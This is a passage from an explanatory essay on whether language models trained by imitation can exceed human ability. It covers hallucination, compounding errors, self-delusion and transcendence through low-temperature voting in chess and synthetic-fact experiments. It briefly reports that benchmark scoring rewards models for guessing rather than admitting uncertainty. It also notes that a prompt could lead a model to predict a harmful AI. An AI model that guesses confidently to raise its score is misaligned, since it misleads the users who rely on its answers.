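The last row shows that learning new facts damaged the model's use of old ones. After 50 passes through the unknown facts, it got only 55.8% right on questions like those it had always answered correctly before. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. Removing the unknown facts also worked. When the training data mixed known and unknown facts, accuracy fell in nearly a straight line as the model learned more of the unknown ones. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question that the fine-tuning hadn't covered, which suggests that the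 model had picked up a general habit and hadn't only confused a few related facts.

How the habit forms is less clear. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings from earlier research. When a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, its reply resembles the replies in training examples that were unfamiliar to it. Newly learned answers also become more likely in unrelated contexts. If the first finding holds generally, examples in which the assistant admits ignorance should teach the model to do the same.

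The way developers test models can encourage guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. If a wrong answer lost one point, for example, guessing would raise the average score only when the guess had more than a 50% chance of being right. They report that hallucinations remained a problem in the latest models of 2025, though post-training had made them less common.

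### Why small errors can compound

Suppose a program learns to steer a car by copying a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain little about how to get back from the edge. If the program drifts there, it is in a situation it hasn't practiced and is more likely to make another mistake.

Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the copier makes a mistake at any one step while it is still in situations the driver would be in, and let each bad step cost at most 1. In the worst case, the copier never recovers from its first mistake and loses 1 at every step from then on. A first mistake at step $t$ of $T$ has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ and costs $T - t + 1$, so the expected loss is at most

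$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

This bound grows with the square of the task's length. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gave the slightly looser bound $\epsilon T^2$, and on some problems the loss does grow this fast.

Now suppose the copier has been trained on its own mistakes, so that its error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations it gets itself into. Let $u$ be the most that one mistake could add to the total loss if the driver took over right afterward. We can start with the driver in control for the whole trip and hand the copier one more step at a time. Each handover adds at most $u\epsilon$ to the expected loss, so handing over all $T$ steps adds at most $uT\epsilon$.

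With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $u = 3$, the limits over 100 steps are about 5 for the first copier and 0.3 for the second. Over 200 steps they are about 20 and 0.6. The second copier's advantage depends on recovering from mistakes, though. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the trip, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the second limit also grows with the square of the trip's length.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into a training method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It first trains a copier on the expert's demonstrations. The copier then acts, and the expert labels each situation the copier reaches with the right action. DAgger adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new copier on everything, and repeats. In a racing game and in *Super Mario Bros.*, DAgger worked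 better than earlier methods. It is still imitation, because the expert supplies every correct action, but the expert has to be available throughout training.

Pretraining has no such expert, and teacher forcing gives the model no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

### Are long answers doomed?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that this makes language models unreliable for long answers. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of reasonable answers, the chance that $n$ tokens contain no such error is

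$$P = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains no errors is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun says this calculation assumes that errors are independent, which he calls "a very strong assumption".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that the argument also assumes a constant error rate and no recovery from errors. Recovery makes a large difference. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, but a 10% chance of getting back on track at each step after that, in the long run it will be on track about 91% of the time, however long the text is. Recovery is most realistic when something can catch the errors, such as a proof checker that rejects an invalid step and lets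 the model try again.

Error rates also vary from token to token. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that most of the others are easy to get right. If 50 tokens in a text of 1,000 each carried a 1% risk of error and the rest carried none, the chance of a faultless text would be about 60%. Arbuzov and colleagues built their model from other people's findings and haven't fitted it to data, so it is better as an objection to LeCun's formula than as a replacement.

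However, dropping the independence assumption doesn't always help the model. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3 32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its attempts.

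The researchers then edited the conversation so that more or fewer of the model's earlier answers were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the number of errors in the history rose, and larger models were no less affected. This resembles what happened to Codex, since a good predictor predicts more errors in a text that already has many. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that something similar happens when a model writes a wrong digit and then continues as though the task called for wrong answers.

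Earlier mistakes did not lower the accuracy of models that reason before answering, and these models could also do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps without writing out its reasoning, while the reasoning model R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. Sinha and colleagues also point out that, under LeCun's formula, small gains in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer tasks. Raising that accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the length at which a model succeeds half the time from about 69 steps to 693.

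However, models don't recover from every kind of mistake. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites 2025 research in which models that went wrong in a conversation did not recover.

There is also a theoretical reply. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied copiers trained with log loss, the same loss that language models use. Minimizing it over a whole sequence amounts to fitting the probability of the complete sequence. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that the copier's expected loss is at most on the order of

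$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the highest possible total score, $|\Pi|$ is the number of strategies the learner can choose from, and $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows in proportion to the length, as it does with DAgger under good conditions. This doesn't contradict the $\epsilon T^2$ result, which holds the error rate per step fixed. Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed, and a longer demonstration also has more to teach.

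In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner and demonstrator did not grow with the length of the task. Text-generation tests gave mostly similar but less clear results. The proof assumes that the learner uses the same strategy throughout, as a language model uses the same weights, and that it can represent the demonstrator exactly. If the demonstrator varies its choices at random and each step is scored separately, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task's length.

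Exact representation is hard to achieve for a network that imitates everyone who writes on the web. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can compound again without it. Next-token training can select a model whose error grows with the length of the text, even when the network could express a good one. Adjusting the loss on each token can't fully fix this. A different method could in principle, but it takes too much computation to be practical. So the theory no longer supports the claim that imitation must fail on long texts, but it doesn't guarantee success.

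### What the writer knew but left out

People usually know more than they write down, and this can mislead a model that copies them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew.

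In those records, opening a box always leads to a prize. This is a correct prediction as long as the expert is choosing. When the model chooses for itself, it has to pick a box at random, but it then predicts a prize with certainty, because it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. The real chance is one half:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \text{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

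The first expression applies when you see someone open box $a$. The second, which uses the "do" notation from the study of causes, applies when you open it yourself without inside knowledge. Ortega and colleagues call confusing the two "self-delusion". In their imagined restaurant example, an assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that it's tacos, and then says cheeseburgers when asked again.

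Imitation could also make a hallucination more convincing. A biographer who gives an exact birthday has usually looked it up, so an exact date in the training text is good evidence that the writer knew it. Once a model has guessed a date, it may continue in the confident tone of someone who checked. A doctor's note might also give a diagnosis based on an X-ray that isn't in the text. A model trained to imitate such notes can learn to write the diagnosis, and the treatment that follows from it, without seeing an X-ray.

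The problem disappears if the text includes everything the expert relied on. Otherwise, the model has to learn to treat its own words as choices and everyone else's as evidence. Ortega and colleagues show that supervised training can teach this if it includes corrections to the model's own actions, much as DAgger does. Ordinary pretraining text contains no such corrections. The chat template at least marks who wrote each turn, which later training can use to teach the distinction.

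LeCun believes that much human knowledge is never written down, because people don't bother to explain what everyone knows from experience. In the interview, he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through sight, around 50 times as much data as a language model's training text. The comparison is rough, since much of what we see is repetitive. Lex Fridman, the host, replied that text contains a lot of this knowledge indirectly, as when a joke about a dropped cup assumes that cups fall and break.

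Writers also leave out most of their thinking. Getting from one line of a published proof to the next may have taken a week, yet a model copying the proof does the same amount of computation for each token. Reasoning traces partly solve this, but they can't recover something the writer saw and never recorded. The model then has to search for it, ask the user, or say that it doesn't know.

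## Does imitating people in principle hold a model to their level?

Invented facts and compounding errors make a model worse than the people it imitates, but better training can reduce both. The main argument that imitation limits a model to human ability applies even to a model that imitates people perfectly.

### A perfect copy gets an average score

Suppose three people answer the same long list of questions and get 60%, 50% and 40% of them right. A model then trains on all their answers, with no labels showing who wrote which.

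The model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the real proportions of the answers. If half of the answers to some question are "yes" and half are "no", assigning each a probability of 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.69 nats. Raising the probability of "yes" to 0.9 increases the average to 1.20, because the loss on each "no" is large. A perfect imitator therefore answers as if it picked one of the three writers at random each time, and it gets (60% + 50% + 40%) / 3 = 50% right, which is 10 points below the best writer.

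Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove the same result for any number of writers. Transcendence is their term for a model trained by imitation that outperforms every one of its demonstrators. Let $f_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that writer $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the score for that answer. The writer's average score is

$$R(f_i) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y f_i(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\right]$$

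With $k$ writers, the perfect imitator's probabilities are the average of theirs:

$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Each probability in the first formula is only multiplied by a score and added up, so averaging the probabilities also averages the scores:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

The last step holds because an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. A bigger network or more text would not help, since the imitator in the proof already has unlimited text and can match any set of probabilities.

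If the prompt indicates that the first writer is answering, a perfect imitator copies only that writer and gets 60%. This is one possible explanation for why a base model does better when it plays a competent character. On this argument, though, even the ideal prompt only raises the model to the level of its best demonstrator.

### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on several conditions, and real language models don't meet most of them. One condition is a sampling temperature of 1. At a lower temperature, the model favors the most common answer and no longer reproduces the average. Some chess models have beaten the players they copied this way.

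Another condition is that every writer is equally likely to answer any given question. Zhang and colleagues point out that transcendence may be possible without it, even at a temperature of 1. The writers' shares of the answers would have to vary with the question, because with fixed shares, even unequal ones, the imitator's score is still a weighted average of theirs. If the weakest of the three writers wrote 80% of the answers and the others 10% each, the imitator would get 43%.

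For example, suppose a chemist and a historian each get 90% right in their own field and 30% in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each gets 60%. If each wrote 90% of the answers in their own field and the other wrote the rest, a perfect imitator gets 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% in both fields, and so 84% on the even mix. People mostly write about subjects they know something about, so web text is probably closer to this case than to the one in the proof. A model can therefore exceed any individual in breadth by imitating the right people on each subject, though it still doesn't beat the chemist at chemistry.

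The proof also assumes that every question the model will face could have appeared in its training text. Most requests to a chat model are new in some detail, so the model has to generalize. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover reasoning or new combinations of known ideas.

No real model imitates people perfectly, either. A model's departures from human writing usually make it worse, but not always. For example, a rule of arithmetic may be easier for a network to learn than all the ways people get it wrong, so the network could make fewer mistakes than they do.

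Finally, the proof applies to only one answer at a time. If two writers know opposite halves of the questions and always repeat their own mistakes on the rest, each gets 50%, however many attempts they make. An imitator with an even chance of copying either writer on each attempt also gets 50% on a single attempt, but in ten attempts it will answer about 99.9% of the questions correctly at least once. This only helps if someone can tell which of the ten answers is right.

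### Can a copy make a discovery?

A second argument for a ceiling comes from David Silver, who led much of the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but think that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important subjects. Existing human data can't contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people currently understand.

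Silver and Sutton illustrate this with a thought experiment. An AI system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. A system trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by making predictions, running experiments and changing their minds. Silver and Sutton conclude that even a sophisticated system will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge" if it can't test its ideas against the world.

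Silver and Sutton make a similar argument about training on human ratings. An expert who judges a cake recipe before anyone has baked it may reject an excellent cake, and a model trained on that expert's ratings will learn to avoid the recipe. They would rather train on reports from people who have eaten the cake. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup*, gives a real example of experts misjudging a good idea. In AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the commentators thought the program's 37th move was a mistake, but it turned out to be a key to winning. Human raters might well have given the move a low rating.

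Sutton went further in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*). He argued that a real model of the world predicts what will happen, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say. He also said that a language model has no goal, so nothing makes one reply right and another wrong. Patel objected that the model does predict the next token, that training can correct this prediction, and that imitation gives the model a useful starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that the next token is something the model should say, not a prediction of how the world will respond.

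Both have continued to make this case in 2026. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to build systems that learn from experience. In an announcement by the chipmaker NVIDIA, Silver said researchers have largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what humans already know, and that the harder problem is building systems that discover new knowledge for themselves. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, a company with similar aims. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, an opinion that isn't based on any measurement.

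Sutton gave his most precise version of the argument in a 2026 talk, covered in The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He described discovery as three steps: producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work. A language model can produce plenty of variations, but if it can't tell which are good, the good ones get lost among the bad.

Sutton limits this criticism to models that don't evaluate their own output. In the talk, he credits AlphaGo, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code with real discovery, because each gets outside feedback, such as a game result, a proof checker or a software test. Some of these systems also began with imitation. AlphaProof, for example, started from about 100,000 formal proofs in a collection that mathematicians had built up over many years. Sutton's narrower claim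 is therefore compatible with a superhuman system that gets most of its knowledge from human text, as long as something else checks its ideas.

The argument that human data can't contain new discoveries is weaker than the argument about evaluation. A model that has learned to multiply can work out products that nobody has written down. Similarly, a new theorem is missing from the training text but follows from axioms and methods that are in it. AI systems have since proved theorems that no person had proved. Their training included more than imitation, so these proofs don't refute Silver and Sutton. Sutton treats mathematics as a special case. He told Patel that it is closer to computation, while knowledge of the physical world has to come from experience.

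Some knowledge can't come from text. If nobody has measured how a new drug affects the liver, and the effect can't be inferred from known biology, a model can't learn it by reading. A human scientist who only reads has the same limit, because it comes from the lack of experiments rather than from imitation.

The thought experiment about old ways of thinking also leaves out measurements that people recorded but didn't yet understand. By 1900, astronomers had published measurements of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't fully explain, and no one had the right theory until Einstein supplied it in 1915. A model trained on the astronomers' papers could have predicted the published numbers better by working out Einstein's theory itself, so training to predict human text would have rewarded an understanding that no human had.

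### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Many people who reject the idea of a human ceiling argue that pretraining trains a model to predict human writers rather than to be like them, and that predicting someone can take more ability than that person has.

One example is a web page that lists numbers with their prime factors, such as "7,387 = 83 × 89". The author can make the list by choosing pairs of primes and multiplying them. The product comes first on each line, so the model has to find the factors to predict the rest. That isn't very hard with two-digit primes. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method can recover them from the product in any reasonable time. The difficulty comes entirely from the order of the text. If the page gave the primes first, the model would only have to multiply, and the author's work would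 be the same.

Scientific papers similarly describe an experiment and then report a result that the researchers found by running it. A model that reads the description has to predict the result without running anything. If it could do this well for a wide range of experiments, it would know more about how they turn out than the people who had to run them. Likewise, a model predicting a report of a football match has to guess who scored, which the reporter saw.

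To predict a page that took someone several days to write, a model also has to work out its content almost immediately.

Some text on the web also records the work of machines. Chess programs that no human can beat have played many games against each other, and people have posted the moves online. A model that predicted all those moves accurately would have to play chess at a superhuman level.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, compare a text collection to the output of a camera. Something happens, people write about it, and a developer collects and filters what they wrote. To predict the final text well, a model has to represent, at least roughly, everything that affected it, including events and authors. Hubinger and colleagues consider it implausible that an advanced model would simulate only one author at a time, because what people write depends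 so much on their surroundings. This argument is also a good answer to Sutton's distinction between predicting what people say and predicting what will happen, because a model can't predict reports of events well without also predicting the events.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to concentrate on simulating what is closest to the people writing. They don't expect it to simulate the whole world in detail, because more detail improves its predictions less and less.

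None of these examples contradicts the averaging proof. The author of the list of primes gets every factor right, so the demonstrator scores 100%, and a perfect imitator can only match that. The same person would fail if given only the product. The proof limits the imitator to the level of what people managed to write down with all their tools, measurements and time, which can be far above what they could do if someone just asked them the question.

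The same gap can lead a model to hallucinate a birthday that a biographer would have looked up. The model guesses unless it can work out what the writer knew, and working that out takes an ability the writer lacked.

### How well do people predict text?

If predicting text were only as hard as writing it, we might expect people to be good at it. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. They recruited 60 people from their laboratory's staff and advisers and from a Facebook group, and paid them $30 an hour to play an online game. Each player saw part of a real web page, guessed the next token, was shown the right one, and then guessed the one after it. The players made 18,530 guesses in total.

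The 60 players were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3's most likely token was right 56% of the time on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a public model with 125 million weights, did better than every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, and their accuracy was still between 26% and 32%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the players because people don't think in tokens, and the players had not studied how the model's vocabulary splits text. The game blocked invalid tokens, and the researchers left out cases where the right answer was impossible to type. When they counted only whole-word tokens, which made up 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably, but the models were still ahead.

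Shlegeris and colleagues aren't sure why the gap narrowed. The players may have struggled with word fragments, or people may be better at guessing whole words. The restriction also removed many rare names, which models are good at predicting because their training data contains so many of them.

Some of the models might have seen the test pages in training. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers tested the public models on text from their training data and on similar text that developers had held back. A model with 1.3 billion weights got 54.5% right on the training text and 54.7% on the held-back text, so memorized pages probably don't explain the result.

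Guessing the single most likely token isn't quite what a language model trains to do. A second experiment therefore estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for about 50,000 tokens, but people can say how likely one token is compared with another. If $h(y \mid c)$ is the probability that a person gives to the real next token $y$ after the passage $c$, then

$$h(y \mid c) = \left(\sum_{x} \frac{h(x \mid c)}{h(y \mid c)}\right)^{-1}$$

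where the sum covers every token $x$ in the vocabulary, including $y$ itself. If there were only one alternative to $y$, and the person thought it half as likely, the sum would be 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the probability of $y$ would be two thirds.

Asking players about all 50,000 tokens would take too long, so the researchers used a small version of GPT-2 to pick plausible alternatives, and adjusted the calculation for how often it would pick each one. Players saw the real token and one alternative, and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. In 1,640 comparisons, 54 people again did worse than small language models.

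This estimate is rough because it comes from only 120 passages, the players could choose from just 11 percentages, and the method assumes that everyone has the same probabilities and bets optimally. But the method tends to underestimate perplexity, which would make people look better than they are. When the researchers tested it on language models whose loss they knew, it was off by at most about 0.5 bits, much less than the difference between people and models.

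Models passed the human level at prediction years ago, so we can be fairly confident that prediction itself has no human ceiling. It is less clear what kind of ability this took. Much of the models' lead may come from many small facts learned in training, such as how often each surname occurs or how a particular website formats its dates. When Shlegeris and colleagues ran their experiments, language models were already better than humans at prediction, but people still generally regarded them as worse at useful tasks such as answering questions and writing code.

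### From predicting people to outperforming them

A model can predict people very well and still write only what they would write. For example, a model that can predict exactly which blunder a weak chess player is about to make will play that blunder when asked to continue the player's game, even if it could find much better moves. A model's text therefore shows only the minimum of what it can do.

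How easily a prompt can elicit a hidden ability depends on what normally determines the next words in that kind of text. On a page that lists numbers with their prime factors, the words after a number and an equals sign are almost always the correct factors. A model that can factor the number will do so whenever the prompt looks like such a page. Similarly, a model that can predict the results of experiments will state its prediction if the prompt describes an experiment and ends where the result would go.

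For most requests, though, such as a web page containing a request for a business plan or a proof of a difficult theorem, the text that follows is some person's attempt. The most accurate prediction is therefore an attempt of about the same quality.

We can try to change this by describing a better writer in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues call this conditioning, a term they also apply to fine-tuning. They argue that careful conditioning could bring out human-level and slightly superhuman abilities. For example, a prompt could show a researcher starting a project and then ask for a document from a year later. To predict that document, the model would have to work out what the researcher would have done during that year.

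But the model treats a prompt as evidence about the rest of the text, and that evidence can be misleading. Most web pages that begin by announcing a complete proof of a famous open problem contain a mistake. If only one in 50 contained a valid proof, a perfect predictor given such an opening would write a valid proof about 2% of the time, even if it could write one every time. Adding to the prompt that experts have checked the proof would help only a little, because people with bad proofs say that too.

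Hubinger and colleagues explain this limit with their camera. A prompt can specify what the camera shows, but not directly what is true. It is also unclear whether a model can predict text dated later than its training data, so a heading dated 2060 may just lead it to write science fiction. And if a prompt implied that the author was an extremely capable AI, the model might predict an AI whose goal is to harm people. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend conditioning models to predict humans, which also limits how far beyond human ability the method is likely to go.

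Fine-tuning on examples has a related difficulty, because the examples have to show the level of ability we want, and people can't write examples of work that is better than any person can do. Other models can supply them, but those models must have got the ability from somewhere. Training on a score for each answer avoids this problem, because checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Evaluation is therefore central here, as it is in Sutton's three steps.

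### Rewarding a skill doesn't mean a model can learn it

Even if a model could lower its loss by becoming superhuman at something, training may never get it there. Similarly, our brains constantly try to predict what we are about to see and hear, and anyone who could predict lottery numbers would be richly rewarded, but nobody has learned to do it. We can therefore infer little from a task's difficulty about how well a particular learner will perform.

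Factoring is a good example because the possible reduction in loss is so large. There are about 10<sup>297</sup> prime numbers with 300 digits. A model that could predict only that such a prime came next would have a loss of roughly 680 nats on it, as much as a strong model has on several hundred tokens of ordinary text. Learning to factor would remove nearly all of this loss. But gradient descent improves a network through many small changes, each of which has to lower the loss a little, and a network with half of a factoring method in its weights would predict the digits hardly any better than one with none. The network also has to factor the number with a fixed amount of computation per token, and as far as is publicly known, the calculation is too large for any existing computer.

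Predicting human mistakes may not demand much extra ability either. If people make a mistake for a consistent reason, such as forgetting to carry a digit, the simplest way to predict it is probably to make the same mistake, which takes no more skill than the people had. If the mistake is a random slip, a better model won't be able to predict it.

A model can also predict reported results without understanding what causes them. Many important results appear in hundreds of papers and articles, and a network can lower its loss on all of them by memorizing the number. In the example of Mercury's orbit, a model could memorize the unexplained part of the motion, about 43 seconds of arc per century. It would then predict later papers on the subject nearly as well as a model that had discovered general relativity. Understanding the cause gives a model a clear advantage only on the first report of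 a measurement, or on one that few other texts repeat.

Those rare passages also affect the average loss so little that a model could fail to predict the key step of every original proof in its training text and still have an excellent score. Scaling laws don't reveal how much a model misses in this way. Researchers estimate the constant $E$ in the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues from the losses of real networks, so it can include more than the true randomness of text, which people often take it to measure. If networks of this kind never learn to factor large numbers, they predict the digits of the factors no better than random digits, and the fitted value of $E$ includes the loss from both.

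## Can a model trained only by imitation beat the people it copied?

A perfect imitator sampled at a temperature of 1 only matches the average score of the people it copied, but real models trained by imitation have outperformed all of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this can happen. If people make different mistakes, the mistakes can cancel out (skill denoising). If people know different subjects, a model can answer each question as the people who know that subject would (skill selection). A model may also combine facts that no single person knew all of (skill generalization), although this has turned out to be much harder.

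### Low temperature as a vote

Suppose many people answer a question with four options. Half of them choose the right answer, and the rest divide evenly among the three wrong ones. A good imitator then gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer about 0.17. Lowering the temperature $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

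$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2. The right answer's 0.5 becomes 0.25, and the three wrong answers become about 0.028 each, or 0.083 together. The right answer's share is now 0.25 / 0.333, which is 75%.

The same method does harm when people share a misconception. Suppose half of them choose the same wrong answer, 30% choose the right one, and 10% choose each of the other two. The table shows how often the imitator answers correctly in each case:

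| Temperature | Errors spread evenly | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 11% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.6% |

Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the demonstrators, though the right answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. They prove that a low enough temperature lets a perfect imitator beat its best demonstrator if and only if always giving the most common answer would beat that demonstrator. Even one demonstrator can be enough. If that person knows the best answer but sometimes slips at random, a model that copies them at a low temperature will leave out the slips.

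The vote is over the next token, though, not whole answers. Suppose 60% of writers give the right answer, split evenly among three wordings that each begin with a different word, while the other 40% give the same wrong answer in identical words. At a temperature near 0, the model writes the wrong answer, because its first word has 40% of the vote and the first word of each correct wording has only 20%. One remedy is to sample many complete answers at a higher temperature and count how many reach each conclusion, regardless of wording. Abreu and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of voting improved a model's performance.

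### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with chess, where ratings make it easy to compare a model with the people it copied. They trained networks with 50 million weights, called ChessFormer, on games people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. Each network learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They did not give it the board, the rules, or scores for individual moves.

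The researchers limited the demonstrators' skill by training one network only on games by players rated below 1000, another below 1300 and a third below 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95% against them, counting a draw as half a win. They then rated each network from 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A network lost a game if it failed to write a legal move in five attempts.

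At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers took positions from the first network's games and compared the moves it had played at a temperature of 0.001 with those it would have played at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the chance of winning by only 2.2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the way weak players often lose, by playing reasonably well and then making one serious mistake. If most other players would have avoided that mistake, the lower temperature removes it by making the network choose the most common move, as a vote would.

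After about 15 moves, nearly every position in a game is new, so the network can't have been counting the moves that players in the data made there. It must have learned enough about chess to estimate what such players would do.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third network failed because the players it imitated made less varied moves. They think a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1500 and 2000 players. They measured how much players' moves differed in common positions and found less variety at each higher rating cap. This supports their explanation, but it is weak evidence about the middle of the game, where most positions occur only once.

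An earlier project, Maia, supports the same explanation. Its developers trained nine chess networks, each on 12 million games by players within a single 100-point rating range. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that each network plays above the level of its training games. They compare playing the weakest Maia to playing a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes tend to average out. But Maia still blunders, and many of its blunders are ones people also make. According to CSSLab (2020), the research group behind the project, Maia predicts a player's exact mistake more than a quarter of the time, even when the mistake is as bad as giving away a queen. Nobody could predict purely random mistakes that often, so players of the same level must have some mistakes in common, and a committee's vote would not remove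 those.

The benefit shrinks as the demonstrators get better. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) notes that each successive Maia chess model improves by much less than the players it copies, and that pure imitators of top Go players had not risen above mid-expert level. Strong players work out many possible continuations before they move, while an imitator has to predict the result of that work in one pass through the network. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), a network trained only on human games played about evenly with people rated from 1100 to 2500, but it also searched through possible moves.

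ChessFormer therefore beat the people it copied, but not strong players, since 1500 is an ordinary amateur's rating. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors isn't evidence of novel abstract reasoning, or of solutions a human expert couldn't find. Voting favors moves that many players would make, so a brilliant move that hardly any of them would consider will usually lose the vote.

### Writers who know a fifth of the facts

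Researchers can't control which mistakes people make in chess, so Abreu and colleagues invented a world in which they could. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the people, places and other entities with fictional ones, so a language model couldn't have learned any of these facts in pretraining.

They then created simulated writers, each with a 20% chance of knowing the truth about any given fact. Otherwise, the writer believed a false version, such as one naming the wrong person. The writers produced 10 million short paragraphs about what they believed, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on this text.

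With 100 writers, the model got over 80% of the facts right when it always chose its most likely answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the writers' 20%. For any one fact, about 20 of the 100 writers know the truth, while the other 80 hold false beliefs spread over many possibilities, so the right answer can still be the most common one.

This case is very favorable because the researchers gave each writer independent errors. Real writers copy from each other, learn from the same teachers and fall for the same plausible ideas. The experiment shows how much voting can improve accuracy when errors are independent, but it doesn't measure how often errors on the web are independent.

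### Answering as the people who know

Even when most people share a misconception, a model can do well if those people seldom write about the subject. This is the case in the earlier example, where the chemist and the historian each wrote mostly about their own field.

For two writers $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that this route can work only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

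Here $r_a(x)$ is writer $a$'s average score on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the text about that question that $a$ wrote. The condition is that, on the whole, people write more about the questions they answer better. On chemistry questions, the chemist scores 90% and the historian 30%, and the chemist writes 90% of the answers and the historian 10%. The differences are 0.6 and 0.8, and their product is 0.48. On history questions, the scores and shares are reversed, so both differences are negative and the product is again 0.48. If each person had written half of the answers in both fields, the products would be zero and the model would do no better than average.

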